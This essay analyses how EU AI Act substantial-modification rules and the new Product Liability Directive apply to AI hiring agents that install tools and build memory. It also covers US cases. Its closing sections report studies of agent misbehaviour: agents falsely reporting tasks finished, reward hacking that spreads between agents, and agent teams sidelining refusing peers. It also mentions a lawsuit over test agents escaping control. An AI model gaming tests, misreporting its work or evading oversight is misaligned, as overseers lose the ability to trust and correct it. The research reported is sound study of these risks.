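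The Commission's AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification under the AI Act but had not issued them by late November 2026. In the meantime, the cybersecurity guidance can offer a method, though it helps little in judging whether a ranking has become less accurate or less fair.

For an agent already on sale before 2 December 2027, the trigger is instead a significant change in its design. Such an agent may have no conformity assessment to serve as a baseline. Under Recital 39 of the amendments, in the Council of the EU text, an agent counts as on sale from the release of the first unit of its "type and model". If one customer's agent installs a new tool, that customer's copy changes, but it is hard to see how this changes the design of the type.

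### The listed spreadsheet tool and the unlisted licence reader

In step 1, the recruiting agent opens the list of applicants with the spreadsheet tool. This is not a substantial modification, because the software company foresaw the call, tested it and recorded it in the file.

The answer could change if the tool's maker updates it. A new version might, for example, skip every row containing a letter such as ł or ș. Many applicants with Polish or Romanian names would then disappear from the ranking, even though the agent had called a listed tool in the usual way. The file should therefore record each tool's version as well as its name.

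The licence reader in step 2 easily meets the first two conditions, because the agent installed a program that was not part of the system at release. It is less clear whether the company foresaw the change. If its file contains the sentence "the agent may install further tools from public registries", the company foresaw that the agent would install something, but it did not foresee or test this tool.

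The exemption in Article 43(4) suggests that such a sentence is not enough. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Under Recital 128, the provider must also have assessed them. The recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits an agent that finds a new way to read a licence. Permission to install any tool determines very little in advance. The company could instead allow only document readers that correctly read at least 196 of 200 sample licences, and test how the ranking performs when 2% of licences are misread. Installing a reader that met this standard would then be a change determined in advance.

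The remaining condition is an effect on compliance with the high-risk requirements. A sensible test is whether the unlisted tool affects something like accuracy, cybersecurity or human oversight. A very literal reading would also count out-of-date technical documentation, because the requirements include keeping it up to date. But every unforeseen change leaves the documentation out of date, so this reading would make the condition redundant. If the tool misreads one in ten older licences as expired and the agent ranks those applicants last, the ranking is probably less accurate than the instructions state. If the tool only turns sideways scans upright, accuracy is unlikely to suffer, though an untested program could still be a security risk.

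Step 2 is therefore probably a substantial modification if the company had not set and tested conditions for installing such tools, and the tool either makes the ranking materially less accurate or fair or weakens security. The company would normally have to carry out the new assessment, because it built the agent to install tools. If the company had disabled this function and an administrator at the logistics firm switched it on, there is a good argument that the firm made the modification and became the provider.

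The tool's publisher may have no obligations. Under the 2026 amendments, someone who offers a tool to the public under a free and open-source licence does not have to make a written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system.

But someone has to test the tool before anyone can reach this verdict. If every unlisted tool were a substantial modification, a vendor with 500 customers, each running one agent that installs two such tools a month, would have to carry out 12,000 assessments a year. The Blue Guide does not require providers to repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect. Even if this reduced each assessment to one working day, the vendor would need more than fifty people working on assessments full-time.

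If no unlisted tool counted as a substantial modification, the vendor could keep relying on its original tests while 500 agents diverged from the version it had tested. The condition about compliance is supposed to determine which tools count. But finding out whether a tool affects accuracy takes much of the testing that a reassessment would, and in step 2 the company does not know that the tool exists.

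### Foreseen adaptation, learning and drift

Nannini and colleagues try to resolve this by distinguishing three ways in which an agent's behaviour changes while it runs.

*Anticipated adaptation*, such as Step 1, is not a substantial modification. It includes choosing a tool from a documented list, using information from earlier in the same session, and looking up documents before answering. The provider must have tested and documented this behaviour and assessed its risks.

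*Learning after release*, in which an agent changes its model's weights or decision boundaries using data from actual use, may be a substantial modification. If the recruiting agent started ranking applicants with the model it fine-tuned in step 6, the company would need to carry out a new assessment unless its earlier one had covered this change.

*Emergent drift* is the hardest to classify. The agent may find new ways to use tools, combine them to do tasks outside its documented use, build up memory that changes how it later behaves, or develop ways around human oversight. Step 2 is a mild case because an installation happens at a definite time and usually leaves a record.

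Memory can change an agent much less visibly. Say a manager remarks in March that two recruits from a distant suburb left within weeks. The agent saves this as a note, and by June it is ranking all applicants from that suburb lower. It has installed nothing and its model has not changed. But if most people in the suburb belong to one ethnic minority, the firm may now be discriminating against them.

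This classification works well for documented tools but only partly resolves the dilemma for undocumented ones. Nannini and colleagues treat only some drift as substantial modification, but they argue that a provider who cannot detect drift cannot tell whether it has crossed that threshold. They recommend saving regular snapshots of the agent's state and monitoring it for drift.

### Whether an agent with untraceable drift can be sold

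Nannini and colleagues conclude that providers cannot currently place high-risk agents with untraceable drift on the EU market. This conclusion does not depend on treating the drift as a substantial modification. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, to allow effective human oversight, and to have adequate logs and monitoring. If a provider cannot tell when its agent has left the range the provider assessed, it cannot show that the agent still meets these requirements.

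The paper's argument is sound as far as it goes, but it prematurely describes the requirements as "currently" binding. Since the postponement, they do not apply to hiring systems until December 2027.

The number of agents the conclusion rules out depends on what counts as untraceable. Nannini and colleagues add that providers cannot yet obtain the evaluation methods they would need to demonstrate conformity for drift in multi-agent systems. If so, providers could sell hardly any high-risk agents that use subagents unless they prevented drift altogether.

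The paper's conclusion seems too strict. An ordinary CV-ranking program can also become less accurate when different kinds of people start to apply, and under the Act its provider is expected to monitor and correct this. An agent's provider can also remove some sources of drift, for example by blocking new installations and clearing the agent's memory after each vacancy. The conclusion is more persuasive as a limit on design, meaning that a provider should give a high-risk agent only as much freedom as the provider can keep track of.

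### Different behaviour from an unchanged system

A provider could object that drift is not a modification, because Article 3(23) requires a change *to the system*. Nobody would say an agent has changed because it ranks different applications differently. Article 3(33) defines input data as data "provided to or directly acquired by" a system, from which it produces an output. The note about the suburb arguably fits this definition. On this view, the system is the same in June as in March and has only received different input.

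The Act exempts learning systems that change themselves, which it would not need to do if only changes made by people counted. This defeats the broadest version of the objection, but it mainly shows that altered weights can count. It leaves open whether changes to stored text can too.

CERRE lists revised system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives, among the changes that may affect compliance. A system prompt is text, like a memory file. If the software company added "rank applicants from this suburb lower" to the system prompt, it would clearly have changed the system. It would be strange if the rule excluded the same sentence because the agent had saved it in a memory file.

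A court could treat text or software as part of the system if it persists and affects later tasks. The note about the suburb would count because it influences every ranking until someone deletes it, whereas a CV is input for only one vacancy. An installed licence reader would also count, but a single query to an outside website would be ordinary use. The Act does not draw this line, and drawing it there would give some odd results. For example, an agent that consults the same unlisted website every night would fall outside the test because it stores nothing, even though it affects applicants as much as if it had installed a program.

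Schnurr's list in the CERRE paper also includes organisational changes, such as new arrangements for human oversight. If managers stop reading the CVs behind each shortlist, mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed. But the software is the same, so this is harder to describe as a change to an AI system.

Even if the objection succeeds, the provider avoids only the new conformity assessment and still has to manage the agent's risks and monitor it after release.

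### Updates to a retailer's recruitment system

Deliberate updates can be difficult to classify too. In the CERRE paper, Schnurr imagines a retailer that buys an AI system its vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department later uses the system to evaluate existing staff for promotion, adding performance reviews, attendance data and a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate it, because the purpose and the likely risks have changed. The retailer would then become the provider.

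He then describes four smaller changes and leaves their status open. In one, the retailer uses the system unaltered for all its vacancies. The use is still recruitment, but a system assessed on shop assistants may rank accountants badly. The intended purpose includes the context of use, so the text supports treating the change as a modification, if a deployer can modify a purpose simply by using the system differently.

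In another, the HR department periodically retrains the system on the last twelve months of applications. This is exempt if the vendor planned for it and the results stay within the limits the vendor assessed. The vendor's file might allow a gap of up to three percentage points between the shares of men and women who are shortlisted. Retraining that widens the gap from one point to two would stay within that limit, but retraining that widens it to five would not, even though the vendor planned the retraining.

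The department might instead change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off on the vendor's own settings page. The vendor foresaw that customers would use these settings, but it may not have tested most of the combinations. Six weights with five positions each give 15,625 of them. A retailer that gives the greatest weight to weekend availability may exclude many parents without changing the code. It would be harsh to make the retailer a provider for using a setting that the vendor supplied. The vendor could prevent the problem by restricting the settings to ranges it has tested.

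In the last case, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model with a newer version, and accuracy changes significantly. This is probably the clearest modification of the four, unless the vendor planned for it properly. Recital 128 lists a new operating system as a change that may affect compliance, and a ranking usually depends much more on the model than on the operating system.

The new model might need a new assessment even if it performs better on average. It might agree with expert recruiters 92% of the time instead of 88%, while agreement for applicants over 55 falls from 87% to 81%. A statement in the file that newer models would be installed would not help the vendor much, because the vendor could not have assessed a model that did not yet exist. A commitment to install only models that pass specified tests for each age group would be much better evidence of planning. Regulators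 of medical devices already approve some changes in advance on a similar basis.

The same reasoning applies to an agent that ranks applicants with one company's model on Monday and another company's on Tuesday, as long as the agent and the outside model count as one system.

### Broad assessments and accumulated changes

Schnurr points out that the scope a provider chooses for the first assessment affects who bears the cost of later ones. If a vendor assesses its agent narrowly, customers who go beyond that scope may become providers. If it assesses the agent broadly, it can make more updates without a new assessment and give its customers more freedom. Many vendors will presumably prefer a broad scope, especially for recruitment systems, where no outside body has to approve the file before release.

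A broad assessment gives customers more assurance than a narrow one if the vendor has tested everything it claims to foresee. But a vendor could also write, without testing anything, that the agent "may use any suitable tool, model or data source", which would make almost every later change foreseen. If a court accepted this, Article 3(23) would rarely apply to agents, and the vendors with the vaguest files would have the fewest duties. Reading "foreseen" to mean that the vendor assessed the change and its likely effects limits how broad the file can be, because the vendor has to test what it lists. This reading fits Recital 128 better, and the Commission should confirm it in its guidelines.

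Schnurr recommends that the guidelines include criteria for substantial modification, such as whether a change adds risky functions or significantly affects bias, along with examples of changes that do and do not qualify. He warns that a very broad definition would discourage providers from improving their systems. To prevent a series of small updates from escaping reassessment, he proposes checking periodically whether together they amount to a substantial modification, though he notes that this would add to providers' compliance work.

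A periodic check would help catch losses that build up over many small updates. Suppose a vendor compares each version only with the previous one and treats any loss of accuracy below one percentage point as routine. Twelve monthly updates that each lower accuracy by half a point would reduce it from 90% to 84% without any of them seeming substantial. If the vendor instead compared each version with the one it originally assessed, the second update would already reach the one-point limit. Article 3(23) refers to the *initial* assessment, so there is a good argument that the law already requires this second comparison. The periodic check would mainly add a duty to make it regularly.

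An annual check would be less effective for agents because it can miss temporary changes. It might find the note about the suburb if nobody had deleted it. But it could miss a faulty licence reader that the agent installed on Monday, used to reject eleven applicants, and removed on Tuesday. The vendor would also have to decide which agents to check, since each of its 500 customers may have one with different tools and memories.

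## Product liability: defects, control and changes after sale

To prevent harm, the AI Act requires an assessment before release and another after a substantial modification. Product liability law applies only after a product has harmed someone. A court then asks whether the product was defective, whether the defect caused the harm and who has to pay. If an agent installs 200 tools and one of them causes damage, the court looks at that one, so nobody has to decide in advance which tools matter.

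The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) sets out new liability rules and replaces a directive from 1985. A claimant does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. The new rules cover products released from 9 December 2026 onwards. The original text covered products released "after 9 December", while the old directive continued only for products released before that day, so neither covered a product released on 9 December itself. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected this by changing the date to 8 December.

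### Software as a product, and the damage that counts

The Directive lists software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The recitals treat the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. They do not count information as a product, so a person who follows bad advice in an e-book has no claim under these rules.

"Putting into service" here means the first use of a product in the course of a business, if nobody has placed that product on the market before. Unlike the AI Act's definition, this one does not mention "supply". The nightly screening program in step 5 therefore enters service when it first runs, and the logistics firm is its manufacturer if the firm can be said to have developed it. A subagent that is a built-in function of the licensed agent does not enter service separately, because the software company has already placed that function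 on the market.

Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses for professional purposes.

Under Recital 24, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. A job applicant whom the agent wrongly ranks last probably cannot claim for the lost job under the Directive, though discrimination or data protection law may help. If the rejection led to diagnosed depression, the applicant could try to claim for psychological injury, but would have to persuade the court that an unfair ranking makes a product unsafe.

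To test the Directive on the hiring agent, we need a harm that the Directive covers. Suppose an applicant does not attach a scan of a forklift licence but sends the firm a link to an online folder containing the scan and 3,000 family photographs. The link allows editing. The agent passes it to the unlisted licence reader from step 2, which reads the licence and then deletes everything in the folder.

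The Directive covers the photographs but probably not the scan, because the recitals exclude data with any professional use. If the storage company can restore the folder free of charge, the applicant may not have lost anything a court would compensate. If a recovery service charges €700, the applicant can claim that amount. National law determines whether the applicant can also claim for distress.

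### Whether the software company controlled the tool

The Directive defines a component as any item, tangible or intangible, "integrated into, or inter-connected with, a product". The licence reader easily fits, since the agent installed it and calls it. The outside ranking model in step 3 probably fits too. It may also be a "related service", a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions, such as live traffic data in a navigation system. That depends on whether the agent could have ranked the applicants without the model.

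A manufacturer is liable for a defective component only if the component's integration was within the manufacturer's control. Under part (a) of the definition of control, a manufacturer has control when it adds a component or makes a modification itself, or authorises or consents to a third party doing so. Under part (b), a manufacturer has control if it is able to supply software updates.

The text does not specify whether either part is enough on its own. The recitals discuss them separately, which suggests that part (a) determines who is responsible for a component and part (b) determines how long the whole product stays within the manufacturer's control. This reading makes sense because, if the ability to send updates were also enough for components, almost every software vendor would be liable for anything its customers attached to its software.

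The software company would rely on Recital 18, under which a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending brands or failing to prohibit something. The company could argue that its agent can install tools just as a phone can install apps.

But a phone's owner picks the apps, whereas nobody at the logistics firm picked the licence reader. The software company's own product searched the registry, selected the tool and gave it access to the folder. Because the agent is not a third party whose action the company could authorise, a court could find that the company itself performed the integration through its product. The company would object that this makes it responsible for tools it has never heard of, but it wrote the function that installs them and could have limited that function to tools it had tested.

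An example in Recital 50 also favours the applicant. A manufacturer presents a television as including a video app, but the buyer has to download the app from another company's website. The television's manufacturer is liable for defects in the app, along with the app's manufacturer. The applicant's situation is quite similar if the software company advertises an agent that reads any document and the agent has to fetch a reader to do so. The applicant's case would be much weaker if the company had blocked installations and an administrator at the logistics firm had bypassed the block.

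### Whether the agent itself was defective

The applicant can avoid most of this argument by claiming that the agent was defective, whatever the tool's status. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. The Directive requires courts to consider foreseeable use, the likely effect of other products, and the product's ability to learn or acquire new features after release. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

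An agent that lets an untested program delete a stranger's files probably fails this test. A warning in the manual would not make it safe. But the public cannot expect perfection, and a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. If the software company had run every new tool in isolation, without permission to delete anything, it could defend its design even if one tool escaped that isolation.

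Locating the defect in the design also helps the applicant show that it existed at release. Under Article 11(1)(c), a manufacturer avoids liability if it proves that the defect probably did not exist then. The software company would point to a tool that the agent installed months after the sale. The applicant would reply that the defect was the agent's freedom to install such a tool and let it delete files, and that the agent had this freedom at release.

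The manufacturer also loses this defence if the defect comes from something that remains within its control: a related service, software (including updates), a missing safety update or a substantial modification. For the office agent, this gives roughly the following results:

| What goes wrong | Can the software company argue that the defect arose later? |
|---|---|
| The company's own update makes the agent delete folders after reading them | No |
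| The company never fixes a security hole that lets outsiders delete files | No, but the argument is open if the customer failed to install a fix |
| The agent installs a faulty tool from a registry that the company approved | No |
| An administrator overrides the company's block and installs the tool | Probably |
| The agent could always give any tool permission to delete files | No, because the defect existed at release |

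Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced knowledge available at release or while the product was within the manufacturer's control. The risk of installing untested tools was known, even if people may not have known that this particular licence reader deleted folders. The public MCP Registry carries a warning that users should assume minimal moderation.

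### If nobody can find the tool's author

Suppose the licence reader's author used a false name. If the author gave the tool away outside any business, the Directive does not apply to the author, and under Recital 15 the injured person can claim against the manufacturer that built the tool into a commercial product. If the author was running a business, the author and the software company are each liable for the whole loss. The applicant can then claim all of it from the software company, which may try to recover the money from the author if it can find them.

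The applicant would have more trouble claiming from the registry. A distributor can be liable if it fails to identify the manufacturer, or its own supplier, within a month of a request. But a business is a distributor only if it supplies products commercially, and the recitals generally exclude open repositories of free software. A similar rule for online platforms applies only to those where consumers make contracts with traders, and an agent that downloads a free tool for a logistics firm is not a consumer making such a contract.

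The logistics firm is not liable under the Directive merely for using the agent. It becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the agent outside the software company's control and then puts it into service. The Directive takes its test for a substantial modification from product safety law where that law has one, and otherwise uses much the same test as the Blue Guide. An administrator's override of a block on new tools could well meet this test. Recital 40 treats a product substantially modified through a software update as newly released when the modification is made, so nobody has to hand it over again. The firm would not be liable for a defect in a part it had not affected.

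If the tool was outside the software company's control, the agent's design was reasonable and the firm made no substantial change, the applicant recovers nothing under the Directive unless the author is found. Member states may pay such victims from a compensation scheme but do not have to. The applicant could still sue the logistics firm for negligence under national law.

### Proving what happened

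The applicant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several rules in the Directive make this easier. Once the applicant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the software company to disclose relevant evidence, which may include preparing new documents from its records. If the company does not comply, the court presumes the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

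If the technology's complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the applicant only needs to show that a defect, or its role in the damage, is likely. The applicant does not have to explain how the AI system works. The company can rebut all these presumptions.

An agent that deletes 3,000 photographs while reading a forklift licence has fairly obviously malfunctioned, so the applicant may not need the other rules. Those rules would matter more if the agent had corrupted a few files over several months.

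Nannini and colleagues regard a breach of the AI Act's essential requirements as strong evidence of a defect, but the strength of that evidence depends on which requirement the provider breached. A breach of the cybersecurity requirement might help the applicant. An inaccurate ranking would not, because the accuracy requirement is not meant to protect photographs. If the office agent has no high-risk purpose, the essential requirements do not apply to it.

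The disclosure rule covers evidence that the defendant has, but the log that shows which tool deleted the folder may be on the logistics firm's computers. If the firm is not a defendant, the applicant has to rely on national rules about evidence from third parties. The log may also be unreliable. Nannini and colleagues cite research in which agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. An expert who reruns the task may not reproduce the deletion, because the same request can lead an agent to call different tools.

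### Agents first sold before 9 December 2026

The 1985 directive still applies to products released before 9 December 2026. It does not mention software, and lawyers have long disputed whether a program on its own is a product. It also does not list lost data as a kind of damage. If it applied to the office agent, the applicant would probably have no product liability claim for the photographs.

Suppose the logistics firm had bought the agent in June 2026 and the software company had updated it every month since. Under Recital 58, an update that is not a substantial modification does not restart the period for bringing claims. By the same logic, such updates would not bring the agent under the new directive either.

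Suppose that an update in 2028 lets the agent install tools from any registry, a change that the company's original risk assessment did not foresee. This is probably a substantial modification. Under Recitals 39 and 40, the modified agent is a new product, and it becomes available when the company makes the change. The new directive should then apply.

The company could reasonably object that Article 2 of the European Union's consolidated text, which sets the starting date, does not mention modified products. Article 17, on when claims expire, expressly gives them a new date, so the legislators evidently knew how to set one and did so only there. I would expect this objection to fail, because a product that the law regards as new must have its own release date, which here is in 2028.

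The recitals also apply this rule to an AI system that changes substantially through continuous learning. They date the new product from "that modification", which is hard to identify if an agent has changed a little every day for eighteen months.

Even for an unmodified version, the sale date can affect which liability rules apply. Suppose the software company first offered version 3 in November 2026, and a customer bought a copy in March 2027. If each copy is a separate product, the new directive covers the customer's copy. If the company placed all future copies on the market in November, as under the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the 1985 rules apply. Courts should prefer the later date, because that guidance does not extend to other laws and a vendor could otherwise keep selling an agent under the old rules for years by making only minor updates.

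Under the new directive, the right to compensation normally expires ten years after a product's release, or 25 years if a personal injury is slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts this period. If the software company released the firm's copy on 1 March 2028 and substantially modified it on 1 September 2033, claims over the modified agent would expire on 1 September 2043 instead of 1 March 2038. Claimants must also sue within three years of when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. An applicant who dealt only with the logistics firm may take some time to learn whose agent the firm used.

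All of this depends on national law, because a directive binds governments and a claimant generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement the Directive. Reed Smith's late-summer survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps and five had made no progress it could find. If a state is late, the applicant may have to rely on the older national rules, which judges should interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can.

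National laws will also differ. Reed Smith reports that Finland will not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make it easier for claimants to use the presumptions in complex cases. The Directive does not expressly permit such wording, so the courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

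### Product liability in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and states differ on whether software is a product. The best-known ruling on AI came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother had sued over the suicide of her teenage son, who had been using the company's chatbots, and the company argued that its app was a service. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that the federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the design defect claim. The court treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, rather than the ideas in the conversations.

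The court also allowed a claim against Google as a component maker, because the mother alleged that Google had taken a substantial part in integrating its model into the app. The parties later settled, so no court tested the allegations at trial. Goldman says in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope.

Under the Florida court's reasoning, the applicant whose photographs were deleted would have an easier case than the mother did. Deleting a folder expresses no idea, so the software company could hardly argue that the claim was about speech. A court would still have to decide whether digital files count as property.

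Many states also protect manufacturers from liability for later changes by others. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the machine's manufacturer was not liable for a substantial modification by the buyer that made a safe product unsafe. The defence fits a case where an administrator overrides a block on new tools, but it fits the original hiring example poorly, because there the agent itself made the change.

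More rulings may come from two cases against OpenAI. In June 2026 Florida sued the company over ChatGPT. Two of the ten claims in the complaint are for product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. In a separate case over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the claims. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

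Congress could replace some of this state law. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under a federal liability law and could make a deployer that substantially modified a system liable as a developer. Republicans in Congress had earlier proposed a moratorium on state AI laws. Goldman notes that the moratorium might have limited suits like *Garcia*, depending on its wording.

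California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than product liability. The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, despite knowing the models were dangerous. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

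California's theory does not require a release, a product or a modification, so it can apply to a prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. The EU's Directive would achieve very little here because Hugging Face, as a company, cannot claim under it, no one has reported that the agents destroyed the datasets they accessed, and a manufacturer is not liable for a product it never released or put into service.

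California is seeking court orders, repayment of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total only $400,000. A court could count many more violations, such as misleading statements to customers, but the orders to change how OpenAI tests its models may matter more than the money.

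### Whether liability could replace a rule on new deployments

Someone who thinks the debate about substantial modification cannot be resolved might propose relying on liability alone. Vendors could let their agents install tools but would pay for any resulting harm. The software company knows its product better than any regulator, so it could decide whether to test each tool, restrict the agent or accept the risk. It would not have to produce 12,000 assessments a year, most of them for harmless tools.

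This argument has some force for damage such as the deleted photographs. The Directive's idea of control also accounts for what happens to an agent after sale better than a single release date does. But the release date and substantial modification still help determine which directive applies, when claims expire and whether the logistics firm counts as a manufacturer. A court would decide these points later, while the injured person waited.

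For recruitment, the larger problem is that the Directive doesn't cover the most likely harm, which is unfair rejection. An agent may unfairly reject 400 applicants without damaging anyone's health, property or files. Those applicants can turn to discrimination law, but they must first suspect that something went wrong, and a rejection letter seldom gives them reason to. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it.

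Small losses create a similar difficulty, because few people would go to court over €700, even with the presumptions in their favour. A consumer organisation can sometimes sue on behalf of many claimants at once, which helps if it can find them and the same defect harmed them all. But when 500 agents have installed different tools, each claimant may have to prove a different defect.

The vendor may also be unable to pay. Suppose a popular licence reader deletes the folders of 40 applicants at each of the software company's 500 customers, and each applicant loses €800. The claims come to €16 million. A company with €2 million in assets could pay an eighth of that, and the threat of further claims would not make it more careful once it was insolvent. The Directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance. If a government did require it, then before setting a premium insurers would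 probably want to know which tools an agent could install, and to be told when the list changed.

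## Why assessing each part does not assess the combination

An insurer or regulator could ask a vendor for test results on every tool its agent may install. Even a complete set of results would not show that the combination is safe, because tools and models that work safely on their own can cause harm together. This matters for the hiring agent, which assembles part of its combination after release.

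### Parts that pass their own tests

Suppose the licence reader from step 2 has read every licence in its publisher's tests correctly, and the outside ranking model has done well on thousands of CVs. The licence reader writes dates with the month first, but the ranking model reads them with the day first. A licence that expires on 3 November 2028 becomes 11/03/2028, which the ranking model reads as 11 March. In June 2028 the agent therefore treats the licence as expired and ranks a qualified forklift driver last. Neither part has made a mistake that its own tests would detect. The ranking model received a kind of input that nobody had tested it on, as the hospital's ward monitor did after another vendor recalibrated the risk scores.

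The agent then saves the wrong date in the spreadsheet, a subagent uses the spreadsheet to draft a rejection letter, and a later round of fine-tuning includes the rejection as an example to follow. A survey, *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), calls this "state pollution", meaning that a false or malicious input at one step enters the record that later steps rely on.

An agent can also break a rule through a series of permitted actions. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a salary spreadsheet, fetch industry figures from the web, summarise text and send email. It does all four and emails outsiders a summary containing confidential salaries. Company policy forbids that result, even though each call was allowed. The hiring agent could similarly send applicants' home addresses to referees, since it is allowed to read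 the addresses and to write to referees.

### Counting sequences and failures

An agent with thirty tools can make 30⁵, or 24.3 million, different sequences of five calls, counting order and allowing repeats. Testing them all at one per second would take 281 days. Installing the licence reader as a thirty-first tool adds another 4.3 million sequences. Most sequences are pointless, such as five calendar lookups in a row, so fewer are worth testing. But the count leaves out differences in the data each call carries, and many tasks take far more than five calls.

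Long tasks also turn small failure rates into large ones. If each step fails 0.1% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 200 steps is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

The steps probably don't fail independently, because they share a model, a memory and often the same documents. In the table, the average failure rate is always 0.1% per step, and only the clustering of failures varies.

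| How failures occur | Chance of at least one in 200 steps |
|---|---|
| Never more than one in the same task | 20% |
| Independently | 18% |
| Only in the one task in ten that has poor scans, at 1% per step | 9% |
| All 200 steps fail together or none does | 0.1% |

Dependence can therefore greatly lower the overall chance that a task goes wrong but can barely raise it. The third row is less reassuring than it looks because 87% of the tasks with poor scans go wrong. If the poor scans mostly come from people with older licences, those applicants bear nearly all the errors.

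All four rows assume that each step fails 0.1% of the time within the full task. If the vendor measured that rate by testing each tool alone, and it rises to 0.5% when tools receive one another's output, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

Dependence has the opposite effect when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Suppose two subagents check the same certificates and each misses 5% of forgeries. If their misses are independent, they both miss 0.25% of forgeries. If they run on the same model and miss the same forgeries, they both miss 5%, twenty times as many.

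*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which nine agents chose between two services. A group completed all eight jobs only if at least six requests went to one service and at least two to the other. In some groups, all nine agents received the same number as an extra input, and in others each agent received a different number. With two of the models, Sol and Gemini, agents chose each service about equally often under both arrangements, but the group results differed markedly. The experiment concerns choices rather than errors, but it shows that how often individual agents do something is not enough to predict what a group will do.

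### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how agents' failures depend on one another in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents were given programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. They could pass that test only by writing code to fit it, which their instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

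When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Suppose four agents work as a team. If each cheated independently 7% of the time, all four would cheat in about one in 42,000 cases. But if each agent that sees an accepted cheat then cheats 94% of the time, all four end up cheating in about 21% of cases. A vendor that had tested the agents one at a time would have no reason to expect this.

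Checking the work did not stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats in the record went on to cheat. Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

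The effect has limits. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and in the networks no agent cheated on a second problem. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating, in one experiment from 61 cheats among 80 agents to 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Every task involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often such a chain would start in an ordinary office.

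### Teams that act less safely than one agent

Agents can also behave worse together without copying anyone's misconduct. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model in twelve tasks that set a business goal against an ethical one. On average, the teams did better on the business goals but followed the developer's published rules for the model less closely. When some agents in a consulting team refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. Refusals explained only about a fifth of the gap between teams and single agents.

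Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95% already brought the average to $1,445. The researchers compared how a single agent balanced the two requirements with how a manager agent and eight coding agents did.

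With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught sepsis cases at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. In another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A vendor therefore can't predict how a team will behave from a model's single-agent results, or even from its team results on a different task.

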